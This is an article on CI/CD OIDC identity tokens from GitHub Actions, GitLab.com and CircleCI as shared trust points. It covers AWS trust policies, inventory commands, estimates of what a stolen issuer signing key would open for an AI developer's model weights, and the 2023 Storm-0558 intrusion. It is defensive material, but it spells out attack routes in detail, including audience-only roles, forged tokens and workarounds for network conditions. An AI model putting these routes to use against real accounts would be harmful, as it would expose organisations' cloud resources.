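# CI Providers' OIDC Token Issuers as Shared Points of Trust

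## How a build job obtains cloud credentials from a signed token

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing a software project every time someone changes its code. Most teams also use the same system to publish the result, and the combination is called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. GitHub Actions, GitLab CI and CircleCI offer this as a service. A team keeps a file of instructions, called the workflow, next to its code. At each change, the service assigns a machine, called the runner, to carry out the instructions. A single run on one runner is called a job.

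Build jobs often need resources outside the build service. A job that publishes a website has to upload files to a cloud account. At an AI developer, a job that tests or packages a model has to read the model's weights (its learned numbers) from a storage bucket. The cloud provider therefore needs a way to tell a customer's jobs apart from everyone else's.

### Stored keys and what replaced them

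In the older method, described in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* documentation, someone created a long-lived access key in the cloud account and pasted it into the build service's secret store, and the workflow presented it to the cloud on every run. Anyone who read the stored key could use it until someone replaced it. Avirneni (2025), in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, lists other problems with such keys: they tend to carry more permissions than the job needs, they linger in logs and shell history, pipelines share them, which makes it hard to attribute an action to a job, and replacing one takes manual work across pipelines and teams. Long-lived static keys are among the most common causes of cloud data breaches, according to *No keys attached* (2023), a study by Datadog's security researchers.

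In 2021 GitHub began giving jobs signed identity tokens. The tokens use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard by which one party signs statements about an identity and others check them. The signing service is the issuer, each statement is a claim, and the service that accepts the token is the relying party. OIDC was developed around people logging in through browsers, but Segat (2026) points out in *Federating Trust Perimeters* that running software can take the person's place. Cloud vendors call this practice workload identity federation.

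This clearly improves security for the customer because the build service stores no cloud key that could be stolen. AWS (Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider in the example below) notes that this removes the need for user access keys. The credentials a job receives expire automatically, and the customer can restrict access to one repository, branch or deployment target. However, the access rules need maintenance. Avirneni finds that they multiply as repositories do and break when a team restructures its pipeline.

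Replacing stored keys with signed tokens also changes what customers have to trust. A secret store full of customers' keys was already a shared target, but each customer could revoke its own key. With signed tokens, the most important secret is the issuer's signing key, which no customer holds or can replace. GitHub's is a shared issuer, meaning that it signs tokens for many unrelated organisations.

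### One job, from start to credentials

An invented AI developer, `example-lab`, keeps its weights in an AWS bucket and releases models from a GitHub repository named `weights-release`. An administrator first registers GitHub's issuer in the AWS account, giving the issuer's web address and the audience value that its tokens must carry. AWS's *Create an OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity provider in IAM* describes the procedure (IAM is AWS's system for identities and permissions). The administrator then creates a role, which is an identity with no credentials of its own that a caller takes on temporarily. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* explains that a role has a trust policy, which determines who may take it on, and a permissions policy, which determines what it may do. In this example, the permissions policy allows the role only to read the weights bucket.

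After that, each run of the release job goes as follows.

1. The workflow file grants the job the permission `id-token: write`. In spite of its name, this only lets the job request a token. The runner receives two environment variables: the address to ask, and a temporary password for asking.
2. The job requests a token and names the intended audience. GitHub's issuer writes the claims that describe the job, signs them with its private key and returns the token.
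3. The job sends the token and the name of the role to AWS's Security Token Service, in a call named `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. The caller needs no AWS credentials, according to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* documentation; the token alone proves identity.
4. AWS fetches the issuer's public keys, checks the signature and compares the claims with the trust policy.
5. If everything matches, AWS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. The job uses these to read the bucket.

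AWS credentials obtained this way can outlast the job, although GitHub describes the access as lasting only for the job's duration. The credentials last one hour by default, and a caller can request anything from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which the administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours. Nothing in the call ties their expiry to the end of the job, so a token valid for five minutes can be exchanged for up to 12 hours of access to the weights.

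### What the token contains

A JSON Web Token has a header, a set of claims and a signature. The header and claims below are a shortened version of GitHub's published sample, with names and times changed to fit the example.

```json
{
  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "example-key-id",
  "typ": "JWT"
}
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-lab@65/weights-release@74:environment:prod",
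  "repository": "example-lab/weights-release",
  "repository_id": "74",
  "repository_owner_id": "65",
  "environment": "prod",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "actor": "release-manager",
  "event_name": "workflow_dispatch",
  "runner_environment": "github-hosted",
  "jti": "example-id",
  "iat": 1796083200,
  "nbf": 1796082600,
  "exp": 1796083500
}
```

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* defines the fields.

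| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alg`, `typ` | The signature method (RSA with the SHA-256 hash) and the type of token |
| `kid` | The identifier of the signing key, for lookup in the issuer's published list |
| `iss` | The issuer's web address |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token; the job can choose it |
| `sub` | The subject, a single string that names the job's identity |
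| `repository`, `repository_id`, `repository_owner_id` | The repository's name, its permanent number and its owner's permanent number |
| `environment` | The deployment target that the job refers to |
| `ref` | The branch or tag that triggered the run |
| `actor`, `event_name` | The account that started the run, and the kind of event |
| `runner_environment` | Whether the runner belongs to GitHub or to the customer |
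| `jti` | A unique identifier for this token |
| `iat`, `nbf`, `exp` | Time of issue, earliest valid time and expiry, in seconds since 1970; here the token expires 300 seconds after issue |

If a job refers to an environment, GitHub ends the subject with the environment's name. Otherwise, the subject ends with `pull_request` if a pull request (a proposed change) triggered the run, or with the branch or tag if not. A subject ending in `environment:prod` therefore omits the branch, so a workflow on any branch of the repository can obtain it unless `example-lab` also sets a protection rule on the environment. Both GitHub and AWS recommend such rules for this reason.

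### The trust policy that accepts it

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-lab@65/weights-release@74:environment:prod",
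        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`Version` is the version of AWS's policy language. `Effect` and `Action` together permit only the exchange call. `Principal` identifies the issuer registered in account 111122223333. Under `Condition`, `StringEquals` requires the subject and audience to match exactly. The alternative, `StringLike`, allows wildcards, so a subject ending in `:*` would admit every branch and environment of the repository.

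Administrators can now test more than these two claims. AWS (2026) announced in February that trust policies can check selected claims specific to GitHub, CircleCI, Google and Oracle. The GitHub claims include the repository ID, environment, branch and reusable workflow. The note in GitHub's guide to AWS that AWS does not support custom claims is out of date.

The subject condition does the most to restrict which jobs can assume a role. The audience `sts.amazonaws.com` is the same for all GitHub customers, as Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* observes, so a role that checks only the audience admits a job from any repository on GitHub. In 2023, Datadog researchers tested this by collecting more than 500 role names, from over 275 AWS accounts, from public workflow files. They tried to assume each role with a token from their own repository and succeeded with some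 of them.

One vulnerable role belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service and gave read and write access to copies of private code. Its policy appeared to check the subject, but the policy's source had two `StringEquals` blocks in Terraform, a tool that generates cloud settings from code. Terraform kept only the last block, without warning, which dropped the subject check. Since June 2025 AWS has refused to create roles without a subject check, but existing roles that lack one remain exposed.

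### How AWS checks the signature

AWS fetches GitHub's public key itself rather than using a copy supplied by the customer. It appends `/.well-known/openid-configuration` to the issuer's registered address and downloads the discovery document, a short public file, from the resulting URL. The file's `jwks_uri` field gives the address of the JSON Web Key Set (JWKS), the list of the issuer's current public keys. AWS uses the `kid` in the token's header to select one key from the list.

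AWS checks an RS256 signature with modular arithmetic. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key adds a secret exponent, *d*. Let *m* be the SHA-256 hash of the token's header and claims, padded to the length of *n*. The issuer computes the signature as *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*. AWS computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and accepts the signature if the result equals *m*. Changing one character of the subject changes *m*, so the old signature fails. Each *m* has exactly one valid *s*, so a token signed with a stolen *d* is bit-for-bit identical to the one the issuer would have produced from the same contents.

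A valid signature shows only which key signed the token. AWS also checks that `iss` corresponds to the registered issuer, that `aud` matches the registered audience and that the token has not expired. It then applies the conditions in the trust policy. Azure, Google Cloud and the secrets manager HashiCorp Vault accept the same GitHub subjects, but each uses its own syntax for the conditions.

### Four ways a bad request can succeed

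Even if the trust policy is as strict as the one above and has no mistakes, an unauthorized person can get the weights if they obtain a genuine token, if the issuer signs an incorrect claim, or if someone steals the signing key or replaces the published key set.

Misuse of a genuine token happens inside the customer's own pipeline. A malicious software package or an altered workflow runs in a job that has `id-token: write` and requests a token just as the job would. Datadog's experiment shows that this is easy to do. The researchers had their own job print its two environment variables and then sit idle, while a script used those values to fetch a new token whenever the previous one expired. The intruder gets only that job's identity. The issuer has worked correctly, so preventing this misuse depends on securing the pipeline.

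In a claim-generation bug, the issuer's key is safe and the signature is valid, but a claim is false or two different owners can get the same one. The OIDC specification requires that an issuer never reassign a subject, but until 2026 GitHub's default subjects, such as `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`, were built from names alone. If an organisation gave up its name and a stranger took it, the stranger's jobs could obtain the old owner's subject and use it to assume any cloud role that still trusted it.

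In April, GitHub (2026) announced the fix, which adds permanent owner and repository numbers to the subject. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 include these numbers by default. All others keep the names-only format, and therefore the weakness, unless someone opts in. The announcement put a hyphen before the number, as in `octocat-123456`, but that string could also be an account name, since account names can contain hyphens. GitHub's reference now uses `@`, which account names cannot contain.

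An attacker with a stolen signing key needs no job and no GitHub account. They can write whatever claims the trust policy requires, sign the token and send it to AWS from any computer. A strict policy is hardly more trouble than a loose one, because the attacker can copy the required subject into the token, and if the token expires after five minutes they can sign another. They do need to know the role's name and the exact subject. Datadog got its 500 role names from public files, and the subject follows a documented pattern, though a private repository's numeric ID may be harder to find. AWS's log takes the user name from the token's subject, so the entry would show the expected repository. If the issuer is shared, the same key works against every organisation that trusts it.

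An attacker can achieve much the same by substituting the key set, without touching the real key. The attacker generates a new key pair and gets the public half into the list that AWS downloads. The attacker could do this by taking over the server that publishes the JWKS, changing `jwks_uri` in the discovery document, or diverting AWS's connection to another machine. Diverting the connection also requires a certificate for the issuer's domain, because AWS checks the TLS certificate that the server uses for HTTPS against its library of trusted authorities. But AWS's *Obtain the thumbprint for an OpenID Connect identity provider* notes that most issuers use a separate certificate for HTTPS. Checking it establishes only that AWS has reached the right server, so the check still passes if the attacker controls that server.

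AWS accepts up to 100 RSA keys in one set, so the attacker can add a key to the issuer's published set without removing the genuine ones, and legitimate jobs will keep working. Anyone who compares the set with an earlier copy can see the added key, unless the attacker shows it only to AWS. If the attacker steals a genuine signing key instead, the published set doesn't change, so comparing copies won't reveal the theft.

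## Finding which issuers an organisation trusts

A token signed with an issuer's stolen key works against every role that trusts the issuer, including roles nobody has used for years. Searching the current workflow files would miss those unused roles, so an inventory has to start with the relying parties. For each one, it should record the issuer's exact address, the conditions a token must meet, and what the resulting credentials can reach.

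### Cloud accounts

AWS calls an issuer an identity provider and keeps a record of each one in the customer's account. The record contains the issuer's address, the accepted audiences and the thumbprints (hashes) of web server certificates. A role trusts an issuer if the role's trust policy names that issuer's record. The record and the role must be in the same account, according to AWS's *How do I resolve OIDC IdP federation errors in IAM?*, so an organisation with forty accounts must search all forty.

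```bash
aws iam list-open-id-connect-providers
aws iam list-roles --output json | jq '.Roles[]
  | select(.AssumeRolePolicyDocument | tostring | contains("\"Federated\""))
  | {Arn, AssumeRolePolicyDocument}'
```

The first command lists the issuers. The second prints each role that admits outside identities, with its trust policy. It can find roles that trust issuers missing from the first list, because AWS has Google, Facebook and Amazon Cognito built in and needs no record for them. Some results will be for staff logins through SAML, an older standard, and will have `saml-provider` in the principal. Many accounts also list addresses that begin with `oidc.eks`, which belong to Kubernetes clusters that AWS hosts. Each cluster has its own issuer.

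The permissions policy shows most of what a role can reach, but the role may also be allowed to assume a second role, and a bucket policy in another account can grant it access. Finding everything the role can reach requires following these links until they end. `aws iam get-role` shows when a role was last used, which helps identify roles to delete.

In Google Cloud, the record is a provider inside a workload identity pool. It holds the issuer's address, the allowed audiences, an optional condition, and a mapping that turns the token's claims into attributes that Google's access rules can test. `gcloud iam workload-identity-pools list --location=global` lists a project's pools, and `gcloud iam workload-identity-pools providers list` lists the providers in one of them. CircleCI's *Using OpenID Connect tokens in jobs* describes a setup in which the job impersonates a service account, Google's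 name for an account that belongs to software. The console lists these service accounts under the pool's connected service accounts.

That list can be incomplete, because an administrator can also give a pool's identities direct access to a storage bucket. Searching the access policies for members that begin with `principal://` or `principalSet://` finds these grants. A member that ends in `/*` after the pool's name admits every identity in the pool, so if the pool has two providers, compromising either issuer is enough to gain that access.

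Microsoft Entra, the identity service behind Azure, has no central list of issuers. An administrator attaches a federated identity credential to an app registration or a managed identity, and each credential holds its own copy of the issuer, subject and audience. An inventory has to cover every credential, using `az ad app federated-credential list --id APP_ID` for apps and `az identity federated-credential list` for managed identities. The Azure role assignments of the app or identity show what depends on the issuer. According to GitHub, Microsoft's Azure login action for GitHub workflows sets the audience to `api://AzureADTokenExchange` by default, so on Azure too the audience doesn't distinguish between customers.

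### Secret managers and package registries

HashiCorp Vault records an issuer in the configuration of a JWT login method. `vault auth list` lists these methods. For one at the path `jwt/`, `vault read auth/jwt/config` prints the issuer's discovery or key-set address, and `vault list auth/jwt/role` lists the roles that depend on it. Each role pairs a set of required claims with Vault policies, which determine the secrets a job can read. Those secrets may include a cloud key, or Vault may create AWS credentials on request. A build job can then reach the weights even though its issuer appears nowhere in the AWS account, because the job presents its token to Vault and uses the credentials it gets back to access AWS. The secret managers of AWS and Google use their own cloud's identities, so the searches above already cover them.

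Package registries belong in the inventory because a build job runs code from the packages it installs. Someone who can publish a malicious version of an AI developer's own package may get malicious code into a job that reads the weights. PyPI, the main registry for Python, calls its use of OIDC "trusted publishing". A project's owner can see the record of its trusted publishers by opening the project's management page and selecting "Publishing". According to CircleCI's *Publish to PyPI using OIDC trusted publishing*, the record for a CircleCI publisher contains the IDs of the organisation, project and pipeline definition, and optional limits such as the branch.

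Projects and publishers have a many-to-many relationship, as PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains, so looking at one package doesn't show everything a repository can publish. An owner can also set up a pending publisher before a project's first release, when the project has no page yet. PyPI now lets an organisation hold pending publishers itself, under the "Publishing" tab of its own page (PyPI, 2025), so an inventory should cover both that tab and the individual owners' accounts.

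A package owner can choose only among issuers that the registry supports, because each provider has its own set of claims, as Larson of the Python Software Foundation notes. PyPI started with GitHub and later added GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState (*Expanding Trusted Publisher Support*, 2024). Its support for CircleCI is in preview. npm, the JavaScript registry, accepts GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI.

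After an organisation has checked its relying parties, searching its workflow files can reveal services it overlooked. The strings to look for are `id-token: write` on GitHub, `id_tokens:` on GitLab, and `CIRCLE_OIDC_TOKEN` or `circleci run oidc get` on CircleCI. This search still misses some jobs, such as those that use the upload tool Twine, which from version 6.1.0 fetches a CircleCI token without any instruction in the workflow.

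### AWS's private and shared issuers

AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* divides issuers into private and shared ones. A private issuer's address is unique to one organisation, which may run the issuer itself or be a tenant of a commercial service. A shared issuer can have the same address for all its customers, so a relying party must check the claims to identify whose job it is dealing with. For the shared issuers that AWS recognises, a trust policy must test a particular value.

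| Value that the policy must test | Issuers |
|---|---|
| Subject | Buildkite, Codefresh, DVC Studio, GitHub (Actions, its `vstoken` address and audit log streaming), GitLab.com, IBM Turbonomic, Scalr, Shisho Cloud, Terraform Cloud, Upbound |
| Audience | Amazon Cognito, Pulumi Cloud, sandboxes.cloud, Vercel's global endpoint |
| Role session name | Azure Sentinel |

If the test is missing, AWS rejects the policy with a `MalformedPolicyDocument` error, but it checks only when someone creates a role or changes its trust policy. Existing policies may still lack the test, so whoever compiles the inventory has to read the conditions on every role that trusts a shared issuer.

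Roles that pass AWS's check also need reading. When Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation*, tried to create a GitHub role with no subject condition, AWS returned an error requiring one that was "not scoped to all". A pattern can meet that requirement and still be too broad. For example, `repo:example-lab*`, with no slash after the name, also matches every repository of an account called `example-lab-tools`.

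An exact match can also be broad, because GitHub lets administrators change what goes into the subject. In one of GitHub's examples, the subject is just `repository_owner:monalisa`, which is the same for all of that owner's repositories. GitHub's API call `GET /repos/OWNER/REPO/actions/oidc/customization/sub` returns the format a repository uses.

The biggest gap in the list is CircleCI. By default, its issuer address contains the customer's organisation ID, which makes it private by AWS's definition. But CircleCI's *OIDC tokens with custom claims* describes a `--root-issuer` flag that gives a job a token from `https://oidc.circleci.com`, an address all customers share. This is a shared issuer by AWS's definition, but AWS doesn't list it and so presumably requires no condition. A job can also set its own audience, so if an administrator registers the root address and tests only the audience,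 a job from any CircleCI customer can assume the role. The policy should test the subject, which begins with the organisation's ID.

More customers may soon use the root address. The developer meeech (2026) wrote in *Add circleci to pypi attestations* that CircleCI was removing the organisation ID from its issuer's path. PyPI's maintainers merged the change in March, though CircleCI's guide still gave the per-organisation address in May.

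### GitHub, GitLab.com and CircleCI compared

| | GitHub Actions | GitLab.com | CircleCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default issuer address | `https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com` | `https://gitlab.com` | `https://oidc.circleci.com/org/ORG_ID` |
| Other addresses | One per enterprise, on request; a separate host for customers on GHE.com | None documented | `https://oidc.circleci.com`, on request |
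| Claims that separate customers | `repository_owner_id`, `enterprise_id` | `namespace_id` | `iss` by default; `oidc.circleci.com/org-id` |
| Token lifetime | 5 minutes in GitHub's samples | The job's timeout, or 5 minutes if the job sets none | 1 hour |
| Published about key custody | Nothing in the OIDC documentation | A dedicated key, encrypted in the application's database | Nothing in the OIDC documentation |

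AWS can't test all of these claims separately. Its condition keys for GitHub include the enterprise ID but not the owner ID, so a policy can check the owner ID only in the newer subject claims that contain it. For GitLab.com, AWS can now test the namespace and project IDs, according to GitLab's *OpenID Connect (OIDC) Authentication Using ID Tokens*. A namespace is the group or user account that holds the project, so the namespace ID in the token changes if the project moves to another namespace.

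An intruder who copies a CircleCI token out of a job can use it for up to an hour, but the token's lifetime doesn't limit someone who has the signing key, because they can sign new tokens.

Of the three, only GitLab has published much about where it keeps its signing key. GitLab's *Use dedicated signing key for CI_JOB_JWT (take 3)*, a code change from 2020, put the key in an encrypted column of the application's settings table, partly so that all servers in an installation would use the same key. The application has to decrypt the key to sign, so an intruder who controls the application can probably copy it. A hardware security module (HSM), which signs without releasing the key, would prevent copying, but GitLab doesn't mention one. This describes the software that GitLab distributes, and GitLab.com may store its own key differently. GitLab's *JWT signing keys should be rotated* says that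 anyone with the private keys could create tokens that give access to customers' cloud environments.

GitLab.com's issuer also signs tokens for human logins. Other websites can offer a "sign in with GitLab" button, and Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* gives `https://gitlab.com` as the issuer for those logins. For GitHub logins it gives `https://github.com/login/oauth`, which is separate from the Actions issuer. A properly written trust policy for build jobs would reject a genuine GitLab login token. In a login token that a developer posted in a GitLab bug report in 2018, the subject is just a user number, whereas a build token's subject includes a project path.

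The keys are a bigger concern. GitLab at first signed build tokens with its login key, then introduced a separate key after a security review. *Use dedicated signing key for CI_JOB_JWT (Vault Integration)* included a plan to remove the login key from the published list later. But the source code in Debian's *jwks_controller.rb* shows that version 17.6.5 still publishes both keys in one JWKS and labels them identically. A relying party that picks the key by its `kid` cannot tell which one is for build jobs, so a thief with only the login key could sign forged build job claims and have the token accepted. Anyone who trusts GitLab.com for builds is therefore exposed to the theft of either key.

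### Separate addresses with a common key

GitHub offers enterprise customers their own issuer address. After an enterprise administrator sends `"include_enterprise_slug": true` to GitHub's API, the `iss` claim in the enterprise's tokens ends in the enterprise's short name, as in `https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com/octocat-inc`. The administrator then registers the new address in each cloud account and updates the trust policies to use it. The policies still need a subject condition, because every repository in the enterprise gets tokens from the new address.

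The enterprise should remove the old registration as soon as the change is complete. Roles that still use it will reject the enterprise's own jobs, whose tokens now carry a different `iss`, but continue to accept tokens from the general address. Anyone with a forged token could therefore use those roles.

If an enterprise has a separate issuer address, a role that trusts only that address rejects tokens from other customers' genuine jobs, because GitHub writes the `iss` claim and a stranger's workflow cannot change it. The Datadog researchers' attack, which presents a token from their own repository, then fails even when the role has no subject condition.

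Someone who has the signing key can set every claim in a token, including `iss`. Let *K*(*i*) be the set of public keys that customer *i*'s relying party downloads from the address it has registered. A thief who holds the private half of key *k* can forge tokens for every customer *i* with *k* ∈ *K*(*i*), whatever that address is. If a thousand customers have separate addresses that all publish the same key, a single theft exposes all of them, whereas it would expose only one if each address published a different key.

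Neither GitHub nor CircleCI documents whether its separate addresses have separate keys. The key sets are public, however, so anyone can compare them.

```bash
keys() {
  uri=$(curl -fsS "$1/.well-known/openid-configuration" | jq -r .jwks_uri)
  curl -fsS "$uri" | jq -r '.keys[] | .n // empty' | sort
}
comm -12 <(keys https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com) \
         <(keys https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com/ENTERPRISE)
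```

The script prints the modulus *n* of every RSA public key that appears at both addresses. It ignores `kid`, which is only a label. Any output means that the same private key signs for both. CircleCI customers can compare their organisation's address with that of a second organisation set up for the test. Customers on GHE.com, where GitHub gives an enterprise its own subdomain, can compare `https://token.actions.SUBDOMAIN.ghe.com` with the general address.

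If the script prints nothing and reports no error, the two addresses currently publish different keys. The provider may still keep all the private keys in one system, where a single break-in could expose them. Until the provider documents otherwise, it is safer to treat all its addresses as one point of failure for key theft.

### A sample inventory

Suppose that `example-lab`, the invented AI developer, has bought a smaller company that builds on GitLab.com, and that one research team uses CircleCI. Its inventory lists three paths from GitHub's issuer to the weights, two of them direct and one through a PyPI package that the release job installs. The most urgent fix is to the role from 2023, which any GitHub user who learns its name can assume.

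| Where the trust is recorded | Issuer | Conditions on the token | What depends on it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS production account, role `weights-release` | GitHub, general address (shared) | Exact subject and audience | Reads the weights bucket | Compare keys before moving to an enterprise address |
| AWS research account, role `eval-runner`, created in 2023 | GitHub, general address (shared) | Audience only | Reads copies of the weights for testing | Add a subject condition today |
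| PyPI project `example-lab-client` | GitHub, general address (shared) | Repository and workflow file | Publishes a package that the release job installs | Fix the package version in the release job |
| Google Cloud pool `research`, one provider | CircleCI, per-organisation address (keys not yet compared) | None beyond the audience; the grant covers the whole pool | Service account that starts training runs and reads checkpoints | Limit the grant to one project ID |
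| Entra app `model-serving` | GitLab.com (shared; also signs logins) | Exact subject and audience | Deploys the servers that load the weights | Count both GitLab keys as able to open it |
| Vault method `jwt/`, role `deploy` | GitLab.com (shared; also signs logins) | Project ID and protected branch | Obtains AWS credentials for the weights bucket | List under AWS as well, since AWS's own records omit GitLab |

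## Estimating what a stolen signing key would open

Estimating the effect of a key theft is mostly a matter of counting the roles in the inventory that trust the issuer and subtracting those protected by a condition that doesn't depend on the token. Roles restricted only by repository, branch or environment still count, because the thief can write those values into a forged token. Heilman (2023), of the security company BastionZero, wrote that someone with GitHub's key "could create and sign any OIDC tokens". BastionZero has a commercial interest in this claim, since its protocol is meant to survive the theft of an issuer's key, but the claim follows directly from how AWS checks a token.

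### Which checks a forged token passes

The table takes AWS's checks one at a time and applies them to a token signed with a stolen key.

| Check | Where AWS gets the value | Does a forged token pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer is registered in the account | The token | Yes |
| The signature matches a published key | The token and the issuer's JWKS | Yes, as long as the issuer publishes the matching public key |
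| The audience is correct | The token | Yes |
| The token has not expired | The token | Yes |
| The subject matches exactly | The token | Yes |
| The repository or enterprise ID matches | The token | Yes |
| The branch, environment or reusable workflow matches | The token | Yes |
| The requested role exists | The caller's request | Only if the thief knows the role's identifier |
| The request comes from an allowed network | AWS's own view of the connection | Only if the thief controls a machine on that network |

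Numeric repository IDs stop a stranger who takes over an abandoned name, because GitHub's issuer fills in the number. A thief who has the signing key can bypass the issuer and copy the number into a forged token. The number isn't secret, since it appears in every token that the repository's jobs request. Adding more exact conditions on claims therefore doesn't make a policy any safer from a key thief.

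Some safeguards that seem independent of the token don't stop a thief who can sign one. On Google Cloud, an administrator can require the `runner_environment` claim to be `self-hosted`, but Google gets this information only from the token, which the thief can forge. GitHub's environment protection rules can make a job wait for a colleague's approval before it deploys to `prod`, but GitHub enforces them when a job starts, and the thief doesn't need to start one. Deleting a repository doesn't stop the thief from assuming the roles it used, because AWS never checks that the repository still exists.

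AWS could catch a forged token if it could ask GitHub whether GitHub had issued it. Google does something similar for its own services, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Google records a unique identifier for each credential in a database so that it can later recognise the credentials it issued. The Board, a panel that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents, recommends this method to cloud providers but adds that it can't protect third-party services that rely on a provider's tokens. AWS is such a third party to GitHub, so it must rely on the signature alone.

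### What still stands in the way

The thief has to specify which role they want. On AWS, they need the account's 12-digit number and the role's name. On Azure, they need the IDs of the app and the customer's directory, and on Google Cloud, the project's number and the names of the pool and provider. The cloud providers designed these as identifiers, not passwords, and teams routinely write them into workflow files, where Datadog's researchers found some.

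An estimate should count a role as open even if its name has never appeared in public. An outsider may have trouble finding role names if a company's workflow files are all private, but someone who has broken into a build service deeply enough to take its signing key may well be able to read its customers' private workflow files too.

A network condition is a better obstacle, because AWS directly observes where a request comes from. The condition can be in the trust policy, where it stops the thief from getting credentials, or on the storage bucket, where it stops the thief from using them. It has to specify a network that outsiders can't join. If the policy allows the build service's own address range, the thief can open an account with that service and send the forged token from a job.

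HashiCorp Vault often gets the same protection by accident. Many companies run it on a server that outsiders can't connect to, so a thief can't present a token to it. Whoever compiles the estimate should confirm this for each Vault server, because a company whose jobs run on GitHub's machines must have opened some route from those machines to Vault.

### An example with 120 roles

A hypothetical AI developer, larger than `example-lab`, has 120 AWS roles that trust GitHub's issuer. Eight of them can read model weights. Three of those eight also require the request to come from the company's network, and none of the other 117 roles do.

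A stolen signing key opens every role that trusts the issuer, except those with an outside condition that the thief can't meet. Here, 120 roles trust the issuer and 3 of them have such a condition, so the key opens 117. Eight of the 120 can read weights, including the 3 that the key can't open, so the thief can reach weights through 5 roles.

The same sum shows how much various changes would help.

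| Change | Roles the key opens | Of these, roles that read weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 5 |
| Require numeric repository IDs on all 120 roles | 117 | 5 |
| Delete 40 unused roles, none of which reads weights | 77 | 5 |
| Take weight access away from two of the five open roles | 117 | 3 |
| Add the network condition to the five open roles | 112 | 0 |

These figures are a minimum because they count only what each role can do directly. If one of the other 112 open roles deploys code to servers inside the company's network, the thief can use it to run a program on such a server and send the next forged token from there. This satisfies the network condition, so the key now opens all 120 roles, including all eight that read weights. A role that can edit trust policies or permissions gives the thief the same access more directly. Build roles often have powers of this kind because their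 purpose is to deploy software.

The zero in the last row is therefore correct only if none of the 112 gives a foothold in the network. Both the direct count and the count after following each role's links to the end are worth reporting.

### Package registries and other customers

A registry such as PyPI has even fewer defenses against a key thief. Its record of a trusted GitHub publisher lists values that PyPI compares with the token, such as the repository and the workflow file, and the thief can forge a token that matches all of them. The thief doesn't need to discover a role name. The package's name is public and, for open-source projects, the repository and workflow file usually are too. The record also can't restrict which networks a token is used from.

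A forged token could therefore let the thief publish a malicious version of the AI developer's own package. If one of the three network-restricted jobs installs that version, the malicious code runs on a machine inside the company's network, with whatever access the job has. This bypasses the network condition without sending AWS a forged token. Pinning the package's version in the job prevents this unless someone later updates to the malicious release.

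The packages can also come from outside the company. A build job typically installs code from many outside projects, and any that publish through GitHub's issuer are open to the same theft. An AI developer that builds entirely on GitLab, with no cloud role that trusts GitHub, can still be exposed through its dependencies if GitHub's key is stolen. The inventory of the company's own trust policies won't show this exposure. Finding it requires checking how each package installed by jobs that read the model weights is published.

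Checking a package's provenance may not help. Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived signing certificates to build jobs, accepts the same GitHub tokens as proof of identity, so a thief could obtain a certificate in the project's name. But Sigstore records its certificates in a public log, so the real project could notice one that matches none of its builds.

If customer *i* has *n*ᵢ roles that trust the key and *b*ᵢ of them have a working outside condition, the key opens Σ(*n*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) roles across all the organisations that trust the issuer. A thousand customers like the invented developer would have 117,000 open roles, but nobody publishes the real total.

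A patient thief would use a stolen signing key against only a few valuable targets, because using it everywhere will soon be noticed and the issuer will then withdraw it. An AI developer whose weights are worth stealing should therefore assume that it is near the top of the list, rather than divide the risk by the number of organisations that trust the same key.

### The Microsoft intrusion of 2023

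A similar theft has happened, though not to a build service. In May and June 2023, an espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China signed its own login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. The group used these tokens to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

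Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and it still worked in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys. It should have opened only personal mailboxes. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, its reach widened after customers asked for a common OIDC address that listed the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one but didn't adequately update the software libraries that it and its partners used to check tokens. The libraries didn't distinguish between the two kinds of key, so Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, accepted the consumer key for business mailboxes. The key therefore gave full access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. GitLab's practice of publishing its login and build keys in one set carries a similar risk.

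Judging by Microsoft's logs, Storm-0558 accessed only email, but its stolen signing key could also have opened other Microsoft applications and outside applications that relied on Microsoft's logins. Microsoft believes the group was selective about its targets, weighing what it wanted to learn against the chance of getting caught.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion. On 15 June its security team noticed odd access to the department's mail, and the next day an alert rule the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, and few if any of the other victims had it. The alerts could have passed for normal activity, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and didn't work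 out that the tokens were forged until 26 June.

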